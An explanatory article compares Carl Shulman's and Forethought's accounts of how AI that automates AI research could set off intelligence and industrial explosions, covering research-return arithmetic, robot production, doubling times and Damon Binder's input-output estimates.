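# Robots and the industrial explosion after automated AI research: the accounts of Carl Shulman and Forethought

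## How AI that automates AI research could speed up its own progress

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, so that each advance makes the next one come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In an industrial explosion, its physical counterpart, robots and automated factories would build more robots and factories, and physical production would grow faster and faster. Most writing on the subject has dealt only with the growth in intelligence. Carl Shulman and Forethought argue that once AI had automated AI research, it could also expand industry far faster than any economy has grown so far.

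Carl Shulman gave the earlier account in a long conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who released it on 14 June 2023 as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman was then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He cautioned that he was recalling several of his figures from memory. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published the later account, *The Industrial Explosion*, on 21 May 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might navigate an intelligence explosion. They call it a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

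The two accounts have a common origin. Before Davidson joined Forethought, Open Philanthropy published his *Takeoff speeds report*, which models how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. Davidson thanks Shulman in the report for "introducing many of the core ideas", and Shulman told Patel that it "spun out of" his own earlier work. Where the two agree, they are mostly following a shared line of reasoning, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

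### Input-output curves

Shulman compares how fast a technology improves with how fast research effort must grow to sustain that improvement, a relation he calls an input-output curve. His first example is computer chips, because the data go back decades.

The data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), an economics paper in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues examined Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that sustaining this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They interpret this as a steep decline in research productivity, with each researcher achieving about an eighteenth of what a predecessor did.

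Shulman says that while research labour rose 18-fold, computing power per dollar rose about a million-fold. A million is about 20 doublings and 18 is a little over four, so each doubling of labour came with four to five doublings of computing power per dollar. As long as people do the research, the extra computing power doesn't add engineers. If AI does the research, more computing power means more labour, since twice as many computers can run twice as many AI workers. One of the four or five doublings then offsets the growing difficulty of the work, and the others make the next round faster.

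His figures match the study only loosely. Bloom and colleagues measured transistors per chip, which grew at a steady 35% a year, rather than computing per dollar. They also calculated the number of "researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. Neither difference changes the ratio much. Research effort grew by 6.8% a year, which again gives about five doublings of output for each doubling of input. When Davidson redid the calculation with computing per dollar in the *Takeoff speeds report*, he got 6.7 for 1970 to 2018 and 4.3 for the last ten of those years. But research spending pays for laboratories and equipment as well as people. AI would multiply the thinking but not the equipment, so the historical ratio probably overstates how much progress would come from adding AI researchers alone.

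Shulman had weaker evidence for software. Software progress is usually measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. He cited estimates by the research group Epoch, based mainly on image-recognition tests, that better algorithms doubled effective compute in less than a year, while the number of people working on them took several years to double. He also noted that some of this progress depended on more hardware, which let researchers run more experiments and train bigger models.

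### Why software comes first

AI could in principle speed up chip design as readily as programming. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, sends its designs as files to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Shulman imagines AI doing the work of a million chip designers, compared with the 10,000 or more at Nvidia. He still expects software to lead, because a better algorithm can be used on all existing chips more or less at once, while a better chip design improves only the chips that TSMC makes afterwards, and the first of those take months to arrive.

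In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate from Nvidia's revenue growth that it takes about 12 months to make as many AI chips as the world already has. After a year, a new chip design would therefore be in about half of the world's AI chips, whereas a new algorithm could be running on all of them within a week of its release.

Software work is also easier to automate than chipmaking. An AI can run a program it has written and see at once whether it passes its tests, without a physical experiment. AI companies can record their own staff at work and train AI on the recordings. But much of the skill in chipmaking passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and chipmakers have to show that a new process works in a real factory.

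### How much help is enough

Shulman puts the threshold for an intelligence explosion at the point where AI contributes about as much to AI research as the human researchers do, raising their effective productivity by 50 to 100%. He contrasts this with the fax machine, which might raise productivity in office work by 0.1% and leave research on the next fax machine about as slow as before. If software had been doubling effective compute every eight months, a 100% boost would cut that to four months. The better AI developed in those four months would then give a bigger boost, perhaps 200%.

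A system at this threshold could still be worse than a human researcher at much of the job, but it makes up for that with volume. It can attempt a problem many times and take the majority answer, or search through far more possibilities than a person would. It can also write billions of programming exercises, with tests to check the answers, as training material that no company would pay people to write. In this picture, the explosion would start long before human-level AI arrived. Shulman noted that factories were making tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. If each ran a mind with no major human weakness, working all 168 hours of the week at the level of the best experts, the research workforce would jump from tens of thousands to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

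Patel objected that progress at a laboratory may depend on a few people, such as Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, and that faster coding for everyone else would make little difference. Shulman agreed with much of this, but replied that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the gain comes only once AI can do the whole job. His threshold therefore concerns the output of the entire research effort, and a large boost to one part of it is little evidence that the threshold has been reached.

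That distinction now matters in practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this means each researcher's total output has more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic directly. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found the company improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from this that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy.

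Taken at face value, a doubled pace with four-fifths of the gain due to AI is a boost of about 80%, inside Shulman's range. But METR's estimate of the speed-up runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR thought most informative. Three months earlier, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) had found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, which its researchers called "somewhat of a puzzle". The most likely reading is that at least one leading company has reached the threshold on tasks with clear answers, but it is much less certain that it has done so for research as a whole.

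### Returns to software research

The loop starts when AI reaches the threshold. Whether the loop then speeds up depends on two opposing effects of each doubling in software efficiency. The next doubling becomes harder, because researchers have already found the easier improvements, but the AI workforce also doubles, because the same chips can now run twice as many copies.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use one number to judge whether AI progress would speed itself up. This number, the returns to software research, or *r*, is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the work ever done in the field) doubles. If AI becomes more capable but no cheaper to run, they count the gain as a doubling when it helps research as much as twice the number of copies would. When *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice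 the effort of the last, the doubled workforce just keeps up, and growth is exponential. Doublings come faster over time if *r* is above 1, but if it is below 1 they slow down and the explosion dies out.

Shulman guessed that each doubling of software would take 25 to 35% more effort than the one before. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the figure is 30%, that AI does all the research, and that the first doubling takes eight months:

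| Software doubling | Effort needed (first = 1) | AI workforce (first = 1) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 8 | 2.2 |

Each doubling takes 65% as long as the last, since 1.3 divided by 2 is 0.65. In the *Takeoff speeds report*'s formula, each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times the effort of the previous one. Setting that equal to 1.3 gives an *r* of about 2.6, and Shulman's full range corresponds to values from 2.3 to 3.1. Davidson's figure for software in that report was 2.5, which is within this range, but the two estimates may not be independent, because Shulman was discussing Davidson's model when he gave his. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, have since put the median estimate of *r* at 1.2.

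If the doublings in the table continued forever, they would add up to infinite progress in under 23 months, which is physically impossible. Any fixed stock of chips has a best possible program, and *r* has to fall as software approaches that limit. So the arithmetic can show whether the loop speeds up or slows down at the start, but not how far it runs.

Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold within the year. They compare that, very roughly, with the yearly gain from software and hardware together when they wrote.

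All of this rests on two large assumptions. The first is that AI does all of the research, but people still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute published in November 2026. The second is that nothing else the research needs runs short. Computing power for experiments is an obvious possible shortage, and Shulman himself said that any other necessary input eventually becomes the bottleneck. The table also ignores duplicated work, since it treats ten researchers working for one month as equal to one researcher working for ten months.

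Davidson's report has a separate formula for the period before full automation. Total research input is *L*^(1−*f*) × *C*^*f*, where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI performs. As *f* rises from 0 to 1, the input goes from depending only on human researchers to depending only on compute. At a given *f*, the input's growth rate is (1−*f*) times the growth rate of *L* plus *f* times the growth rate of *C*. Davidson assumed that human effort might grow by 25% a year and effective compute by 100%, in which case AI becomes the larger source of growth once it does about a quarter of the tasks. This formula leaves out some bottlenecks between tasks, and he suggests in a footnote that about 35% is more realistic. With either figure, he agrees with Shulman that the feedback becomes important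 while people still do most of the kinds of work involved.

### Three loops and three explosions

Software is only one of the things that AI could improve. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by what the AI works on and how long an improvement takes to come back as better AI:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques that companies apply to a model after its main training. The chief delay is the time it takes to train a new leading model, about three months.
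- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The chips get better, but the number of factories stays the same. Fitting new technology into the factories and turning out a new stock of chips takes many months.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. They mine the materials and then build and run the factories. A new chip factory takes years.

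They expect AI to take over the three kinds of work in that order, with the earlier loops still running as later ones start. This gives three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology intelligence explosion also needs better chip designs, but no automation of physical work. A full-stack intelligence explosion needs all three loops, including robots to do the physical work.

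Davidson and colleagues expect a software intelligence explosion to be the most sudden kind and a full-stack one the least. If AI progress takes off only after robots have begun to build chip factories, then the quicker feedback loops must have been too weak to cause the takeoff alone. This is consistent with the fact that adding a loop can only speed progress up. They also use "explosion" a little more loosely than Eth and Davidson, who require *r* above 1 for a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues would also count a single large jump in speed when AI replaces human researchers, even if progress got no faster after that.

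Shulman described much the same order in 2023 without naming the stages. He said AI would work wherever the returns were highest, first on software and later on chip designs, new factories and robots. In his single continuous sequence, software alone takes AI well past human ability before industry changes much. The three-way division also allows for the possibility that the software loop dies out and AI progress has to wait for new chips, or for the robots that would build the factories to make them.

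## How AI progress could pass from software into factories and robots

An intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside data centres, but an industrial explosion would also require AI to take over physical work, so that factories could multiply without more people to staff them. Such industry would be self-replicating, meaning that its mines, factories, robots and computers could together build a copy of the whole without human labour. Forethought expects a network of factories to make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network as a whole can reproduce everything in it, even if no single machine can copy itself.

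Most of these machines wouldn't need to look human. Humanoid robots would be useful at first, because most of today's equipment is designed for human workers. Later, engineers could redesign the equipment and the robots together, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to bring large gains in efficiency.

### Borrowing human hands

Shulman told Patel that many people can picture very capable AI on servers, but not how it would change the physical world. In his account, the change starts with equipment that computers can already control. AI that had used up the easy gains in software could quickly solve self-driving, mostly in simulation, and run many cars at once to collect any data it still lacked. It could learn to control robots in the same way.

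Patel doubted that existing robots were dexterous enough for much physical labour. Shulman added that there were also few of them, with manufacturers making only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. AI would supply the brain, and wheels can often replace legs, so hands are probably the scarcest part. Robot hands are expensive partly because manufacturers make them in very small numbers, and they make so few partly because no software can use them well. Better control software would create the demand for mass production. Until factories could make enough robot hands, AI could use human hands, of which there are billions.

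Shulman imagines a worker with no training in a job wearing a headset with a smartphone. An AI follows the work through the phone's camera and microphone and explains each movement as it is needed. He thinks this would help a great deal because even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. If hand movements make up about a tenth of all work, as he supposes, a rich country could get ten times as much manual labour by moving people out of the tasks that AI had taken over. AI coaching could also help workers in poor countries. Mean world income was about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earned more than $100,000, and Shulman thinks the coaching might raise typical productivity five- to tenfold.

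He called this a "naive view" because it leaves out the time it takes to build tools for all these workers. Ten times as many welders, for example, can't do ten times as much welding until someone makes the extra equipment.

### Converting the car industry

Shulman would have many of these workers build robots in the car industry. He said the industry made over 60 million cars a year and earned more than $2 trillion, compared with tens of billions for industrial robots. If its factories produced the same mass of machinery, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. At roughly 1.5 tonnes each, 60 million cars weigh 90 million tonnes, or 90 kg for each of a billion robots. That is the weight of a heavy adult, so the figure is reasonable as far as materials go.

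The figure of a billion robots looks much less reasonable on cost. The car industry's revenue would cover only $2,000 per robot, while Shulman put the price of the better industrial robots at about $50,000. He said that cars were worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, but on these numbers a car is worth about $22 per kilogram and a 90 kg robot more than $550. He expected AI to remove most of the wage bill and mass production to lower costs further, perhaps to $5,000 a robot. A billion robots would still cost $5 trillion, two and a half times the industry's revenue. The billion is best read as the number of robots that the industry's materials would allow, and reaching it would take far more money or far cheaper robots.

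Shulman cited the Second World War as a precedent. The United States converted civilian factories to military production and raised output enormously, without superhuman managers directing every step. But by his own account the conversion took several years, whereas he expected the new robots to be doing more physical work than all of humanity in less than a year. Better planning would have to explain the much faster pace, and the factories would be making a product that no one has ever made in such numbers.

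### Why factories would lag behind software

Both accounts expect AI to advance in software first. Forethought gives three reasons why AI would take over physical work later than cognitive work. Physical work covers a wider range of tasks than AI research. Data on physical tasks is also expensive to gather, whereas office work leaves plenty of records. And a robot has to handle the messiness of the real world, which a program can avoid. Shulman gave the example of driving, where an AI that practises on real roads might kill someone.

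Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to be slower once it starts. They think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms and about two years for the computing power that a dollar buys. They based the range for robots on an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, after the bank had forecast declines of only 15 to 20%. Falling prices are weak evidence that robots are becoming more skilful. The figure for computing power is also doubtful, because one reader said that the best chips since 2008 had taken four or five years to double, and Forethought accepted the correction. If the reader is right, chips have improved no faster than robots, and the contrast with robots depends on algorithms alone.

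The better argument is that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system once it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. A complex new factory also takes longer to build than a new AI model takes to train. Human workers coached by AI through phones are a partial exception, since the people and most of the phones already exist.

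### Forethought's three stages

The first of Forethought's three stages, AI-directed human labour, closely resembles Shulman's picture of coached workers. AI would monitor workers through phones or other sensors and advise each of them in real time. It would use the same data to improve how whole factories run, and on complicated projects it would track everyone's work and adjust the plan as they went. This stage needs only cognitive advances, so it could begin before robots improve, although its speed would depend on regulation and how well people adapt. Davidson and Hadshar warn that workers might lose some freedom as they become more productive, and are unsure whether wages for physical work would rise.

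Once people were working as efficiently as they could, further demand for physical labour would fund the development of better robots. Robots would gradually take over, leaving people the tasks they were still relatively good at. The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories, where robots outperform the best manual workers at everything. Industry could then replicate itself, and the number of human workers would no longer limit its growth. The first autonomous robots might specialise in making more robots, because that work would be so valuable.

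The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build a very wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect large machines to reach a physical limit on how quickly they can build things. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can take in material more quickly. The engineer Eric Drexler analysed such machines at length in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Shulman thought technology could surpass biology in important ways, but he kept nanotechnology out of his main argument because people dispute whether the chemistry would work.

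In Forethought's account, human labour first expands physical production in general, and robots take over as people approach their limits. In Shulman's, workers coached by AI build robots from the start. This leads to self-replicating industry sooner, but it requires a good robot design, including hands, to be ready at the beginning.

### The tenfold gain from directing people

Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate multiplies three factors:

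| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | A guess about people moving out of cognitive jobs |

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. The gain would be about 2.6 with the lowest values in the two ranges and no extra manual workers, and nearly 15 with the highest values and a doubled workforce.

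The figure for workers comes mainly from two studies. In one, which covered mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of output (a measure of how widely workers differ) was about 20% of the average. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the average produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. The other study gives 1.9 times. Only about one worker in 700 is that good, and AI would have to bring ordinary workers close to that level. In a later reply to readers, Forethought conceded that instruction alone might not achieve this. People also need practice to become good at a physical task, and they would get less of it if AI kept changing how the factory worked.

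Critics also objected to the assumption that worker performance follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, the assumption leaves out most of what AI could gain by spreading their methods. A defender of the estimate answered that studies usually find a normal distribution, even with objective measures of output, and that the clearest exceptions are elite knowledge jobs. The evidence Davidson and Hadshar cite is mixed. A footnote to a different calculation in their note mentions a study in which workers three standard deviations above average were worth 25 times as much in dollars as the median worker. Manual work leaves less room for such extremes, since nobody can lay bricks 25 times as fast as a competent bricklayer. The factor of 2 so seems reasonable for repetitive work, but it may be too low where one person's mistake or good idea affects a whole production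 line.

Davidson and Hadshar used three papers on how much productivity varies among firms. They counted a gain of two standard deviations instead of three because AI could improve a firm's planning quickly but would take longer to improve its equipment. The first factor may already include some of this gain, since firms can be productive partly because they have good workers.

The doubling of the manual workforce has the least support. One reader objected that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so even a mass move out of offices would not double their number. Many former office workers might also prefer to live on benefits. Factories could recruit subsistence farmers with higher wages, but someone would first have to supply tractors to work the land. The doubling is easier to imagine in a rich country with many office workers. Forethought has said that its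 estimate as a whole fits the United States better than poorer countries, where coaching might achieve more. Its factor of 2 is still more cautious than Shulman's 10, which also counts the hours when factory workers' hands are idle.

The supply of materials would also limit output. Most mines, metal plants and chemical plants already run day and night, so better-directed workers couldn't produce much more by adding shifts. The tonnage of goods therefore looks unlikely to rise tenfold without new plants. Their value could more plausibly rise that much, because factories could switch to products worth more per kilogram, such as robots instead of cars.

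### Could AI skip a stage?

Several readers thought that superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, would have little use for the first two stages. They reasoned that if it could develop nanotechnology in one laboratory within days, it would not need to build large robots first. Forethought agreed that there was some chance AI would go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology, and said it had never meant the stages to rule this out. In the note, Forethought assumes only plentiful AI labour at the level of top human experts.

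This assumption accounts for much of the disagreement. AI at the level of top experts would still need many experiments, and equipment to run them, to develop nanotechnology. A far more capable AI might replace some of those experiments with simulations, but accurate simulations could take more computing power than the world has, in which case industry would have to build more chips first. No one has shown that general-purpose nanotechnology is possible, whereas factories, robots and trainable workers already exist. The first two stages are therefore a safer basis for a forecast, even if a superintelligent AI would skip them.

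Another reader argued that AI could skip coaching human workers, because it might adapt drones and old factory machines to new tasks faster than people could learn them. A related objection is that companies might deploy capable robots widely before any intelligence explosion. Tesla's cars and the world's drones are possible precedents, since the hardware is already in use and lacks only better AI to run it. If general-purpose robots followed the same pattern, much of the second stage could begin as soon as the AI was ready. Both objections depend on how many useful machines are already in place.

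### Robots in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Most of these robots are programmable arms that do a set job in a fixed place. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values annual installations at $16.7 billion. If that covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, they cost about $31,000 each on average.

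Humanoids are far fewer, and estimates of their number vary widely. For 2025, Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the federation's first count, which excludes consumer and military models. Fortune (2026) cites more than 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the highest figure. The range is wider for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 worldwide, while Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry group's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) puts Counterpoint's total for the year through September at more than 38,000.

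In May 2025, Forethought estimated that under 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made, a deliberately generous upper limit. The total included about 27,000 Pepper and 19,000 Nao robots, both from the Japanese company SoftBank, and 53,000 social and companion robots, some of them probably counted twice. Few of these machines could do factory work. According to Counterpoint, manufacturers delivered about 54,000 humanoids from the start of 2025 to September 2026, so a large share of all the humanoids in existence are less than two years old.

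They have also become cheaper, at least at the lower end. Forethought estimated that a humanoid costs $30,000 to $150,000 to make and used $100,000 in its calculations. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that China's AgiBot, the largest maker, had first-half revenue of close to $300 million and shipped 9,700 humanoids. That works out to at most $31,000 each, about the same as an industrial arm. But AgiBot's range includes small models for shows and teaching, so a robot fit for factory work may cost considerably more.

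Few humanoids work in factories. Counterpoint Research found that 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. In industry, the most practical uses are standardised tasks such as moving materials, sorting and inspection. AgiBot has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and its competitor Galbot has tested robots on lines at the battery maker CATL. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers, among the earliest customers, are running trials with single- or double-digit numbers of robots per plant.

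Most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely, according to the federation's press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). It adds that training and maintenance are expensive and that the business case is weak, particularly in industry. Better AI could remove the need for remote control and some of the training cost, but there would be only tens of thousands of humanoids for it to control. The comparison with Tesla's cars therefore suits industrial arms much better than humanoids.

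Counterpoint Research expects humanoid robot shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Shulman's figure of a billion robots a year is 20,000 times that. If AI mastered physical work in the next few years, it would still have to rely on people for nearly all manual labor.

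## How fast automated industry could double in size

Going from today's tens of thousands of humanoid robots to a billion would take about 14 doublings. According to Forethought, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. At that pace, 14 doublings would take about 85 years. They would take 14 years at one doubling a year, and little more than a year at one a month. Much of the case for an industrial explosion therefore depends on the doubling time.

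### Buying a robot and copying an industry

Shulman starts from payback time, which is how long a machine takes to earn its purchase price. In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he put the price of a leading AI chip at about $30,000. A chip doing work worth $100 an hour would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. A $50,000 industrial robot that produced a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year would pay for itself in months.

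Physical replication takes longer. Shulman told Patel that the relevant measure is the time a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce another set of the same size. If a factory lasts ten years, the price of each year's robots covers about a tenth of its cost. But doubling industry in one year requires building a whole new factory for that year's output, so the capital cost rises about tenfold.

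Shulman expects savings from AI labour, mass production and better designs to offset the rise in capital costs by cutting the cost of a $50,000 robot perhaps tenfold, to $5,000. Even if the whole $5,000 were capital cost and rose tenfold, the robot would cost $50,000 again and would still repay that in months. He concludes that the number of robots would at first double in less than a year, and later in a few months. But both tenfold figures are rough guesses. If the savings were only threefold and capital costs still rose tenfold, the robot would cost about $167,000 and might need most of a year to repay it.

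Chips leave more room for error. Shulman noted that TSMC had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion in plant and equipment. If TSMC's customers had to pay that $100 billion in one year, prices would rise to at most 2.4 times what they were. A $30,000 chip would then cost about $73,000, which it could earn in a month. This calculation leaves out the factories of TSMC's suppliers, which would also have to double.

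### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought first compares the value US manufacturers add in a year with the physical capital they use. In 2022, they added $2.6 trillion (sales minus the materials and services they bought) and used $5.4 trillion of capital. (Both figures are in billions in Forethought's note, but the ratio is the same.) If manufacturers made nothing but new capital, they would need about two years to match the existing stock.

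Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. The simple ratio leaves out human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for this. They also think management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. This last step accounts for most of the reduction and relies on the same studies of productive workers and firms as their tenfold estimate for AI-directed human labour.

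Their second estimate starts with a US manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times as much work, and double that if AI directed it with the skill of the best workers. It would then produce $240,000 worth of work a year and repay a $100,000 construction cost in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar correct this estimate for the problem Shulman raised. If industry doubles every two years, a factory that lasts ten years costs five times as much per robot, but each robot earns nearly five times its own cost, so the investment roughly breaks even. Factories also take one or two years to build, whereas a five-month doubling time would require new ones within weeks. With these corrections, the estimated doubling time is one to two years. Cheap AI labour might halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the estimate back to about a year or less.

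The note's main text puts the first doublings at about a year, but the appendix with the calculations concludes that they would take "a few years". According to the appendix, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. A two-year doubling time therefore has some precedent, but a one-year doubling time requires AI to greatly improve management or reduce costs.

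### How experience would shorten the doublings

If robots became half as expensive to make, the same industry could make twice as many, and the doubling time would halve. Forethought uses experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total number ever made, to estimate how soon this would happen. That total has to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve costs in hardware industries, 2 to 10 times in energy, and about three times in the economy as a whole. Computer chips need only a fifth of a doubling, but Davidson and Hadshar treat them as an outlier and expect robots to need one to five doublings.

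Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that every three doublings halve the cost:

| Doublings | Time for each | Time for all three | Size at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3 years | 8 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 64 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 9 months | 512 |

Industry would be 512 times its original size after five and a quarter years. The total time would stay under six years however many doublings followed, so physical limits would have to end the process before then. The six-year limit is the first doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings that halve the cost, and then by two. If one doubling halved the cost, the limit would be two years, and if it took five, the limit would be ten.

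Forethought warns that one kind of capital could hold back everything else if it has no substitute and its cost falls slowly as cumulative production grows. The problem is serious because humanoid robots are new, so the total ever made can double quickly. People have been making steel and concrete for so long that doubling those totals would take far more output. Robots could therefore become cheap well before the factories around them did.

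### Limits from biology

Experience curves don't give a believable maximum growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar extend them until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough for 100 trillion robots drawing 100 watts each. By then the doubling time would be a few days on their cautious assumptions and less than a second on their aggressive ones.

Forethought bases a more realistic limit on how fast animals reproduce. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double in about a day and a rat population in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that the robot population might eventually double in days or weeks. Shulman also cites cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight and can double in 12 hours to a day.

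Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman agreed, but attributed much of the difference to limited food and the time spent learning. Farmers have bred chickens that, with unlimited feed, grow larger than a wild adult within six weeks. Humans spend years learning, but a company can copy a trained AI onto every new computer.

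That explains why machines need not copy themselves as slowly as people do, but it doesn't show that they could do so as fast as flies. A fly can't make steel or computer chips, and no one can load software into its brain, as both Shulman and Forethought acknowledge. Biology proves that some complex systems can copy themselves within days, but this doesn't prove that an industrial economy could.

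### Binder's test against production data

In the first part of his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder used much more detailed data to estimate how fast automated industry could double. Binder is a physicist by training and works at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. His result is only partly independent of Forethought's, because he pointed Davidson and Hadshar to their first method and Davidson commented on his work.

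Binder used US input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He added data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs, and how quickly these wear out. He used all this to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

To see how doubling time is calculated, suppose an industry makes $1 of goods a year with $1 of equipment. It uses 40 cents as materials and 10 cents to replace worn-out equipment. The other 50 cents become new equipment, so the growth rate is 0.5 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, or 0.69 ÷ 0.5, which is about 1.4 years.

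For the whole economy, the equation is *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*, where *x* is the list of every industry's output. For each dollar of an industry's output, *A* gives the goods it uses up, *D* the goods that replace its worn-out capital, and *B* the capital it needs. Binder solves for *g*, the growth rate at which all industries can expand together.

He starts with free labour and adds one cost at a time. The figures below assume that plants run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with stops for maintenance:

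| Cost added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption, with ordinary saving | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots and computing has little effect on Binder's estimate of the doubling time. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000, but even if robots and computing each cost ten times his central estimate, the doubling time is 1.5 years before the later costs are included. His result is therefore much less sensitive to the price of robots than Shulman's.

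Construction lags matter more, because an unfinished factory ties up materials while the rest of the economy grows. Binder assumes average lags of a month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

Consumption slows growth the most. Binder models consumption with a standard economic model of how people trade spending now against having more later. Working hours also matter. If plants kept their present hours, the economy would double in about 1.5 years with everything reinvested and about three years with ordinary saving. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, those times would fall to nine months and 1.2 years, respectively.

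### A slow start

These growth rates apply to an economy that already concentrates on reproducing itself. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, compared with about 1% in the United States today. The United States would need time to reach that share because it has too few factories that make equipment for other factories. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, and another two years to double again.

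Machinery and metals could double within months because they start from a small share, but power generation would take longer because it is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since most are in use or, like houses, are little help in making machines.

Binder's model projects tens of millions of robots after a few years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Shulman expected converted car factories to produce, in less than a year, enough robots to do more work than humanity. The estimates differ partly because Binder assumes no new technology. But better designs would not immediately supply the machine tools and electricity that the new robots need, so Binder's slower estimate is more convincing for the first few years.

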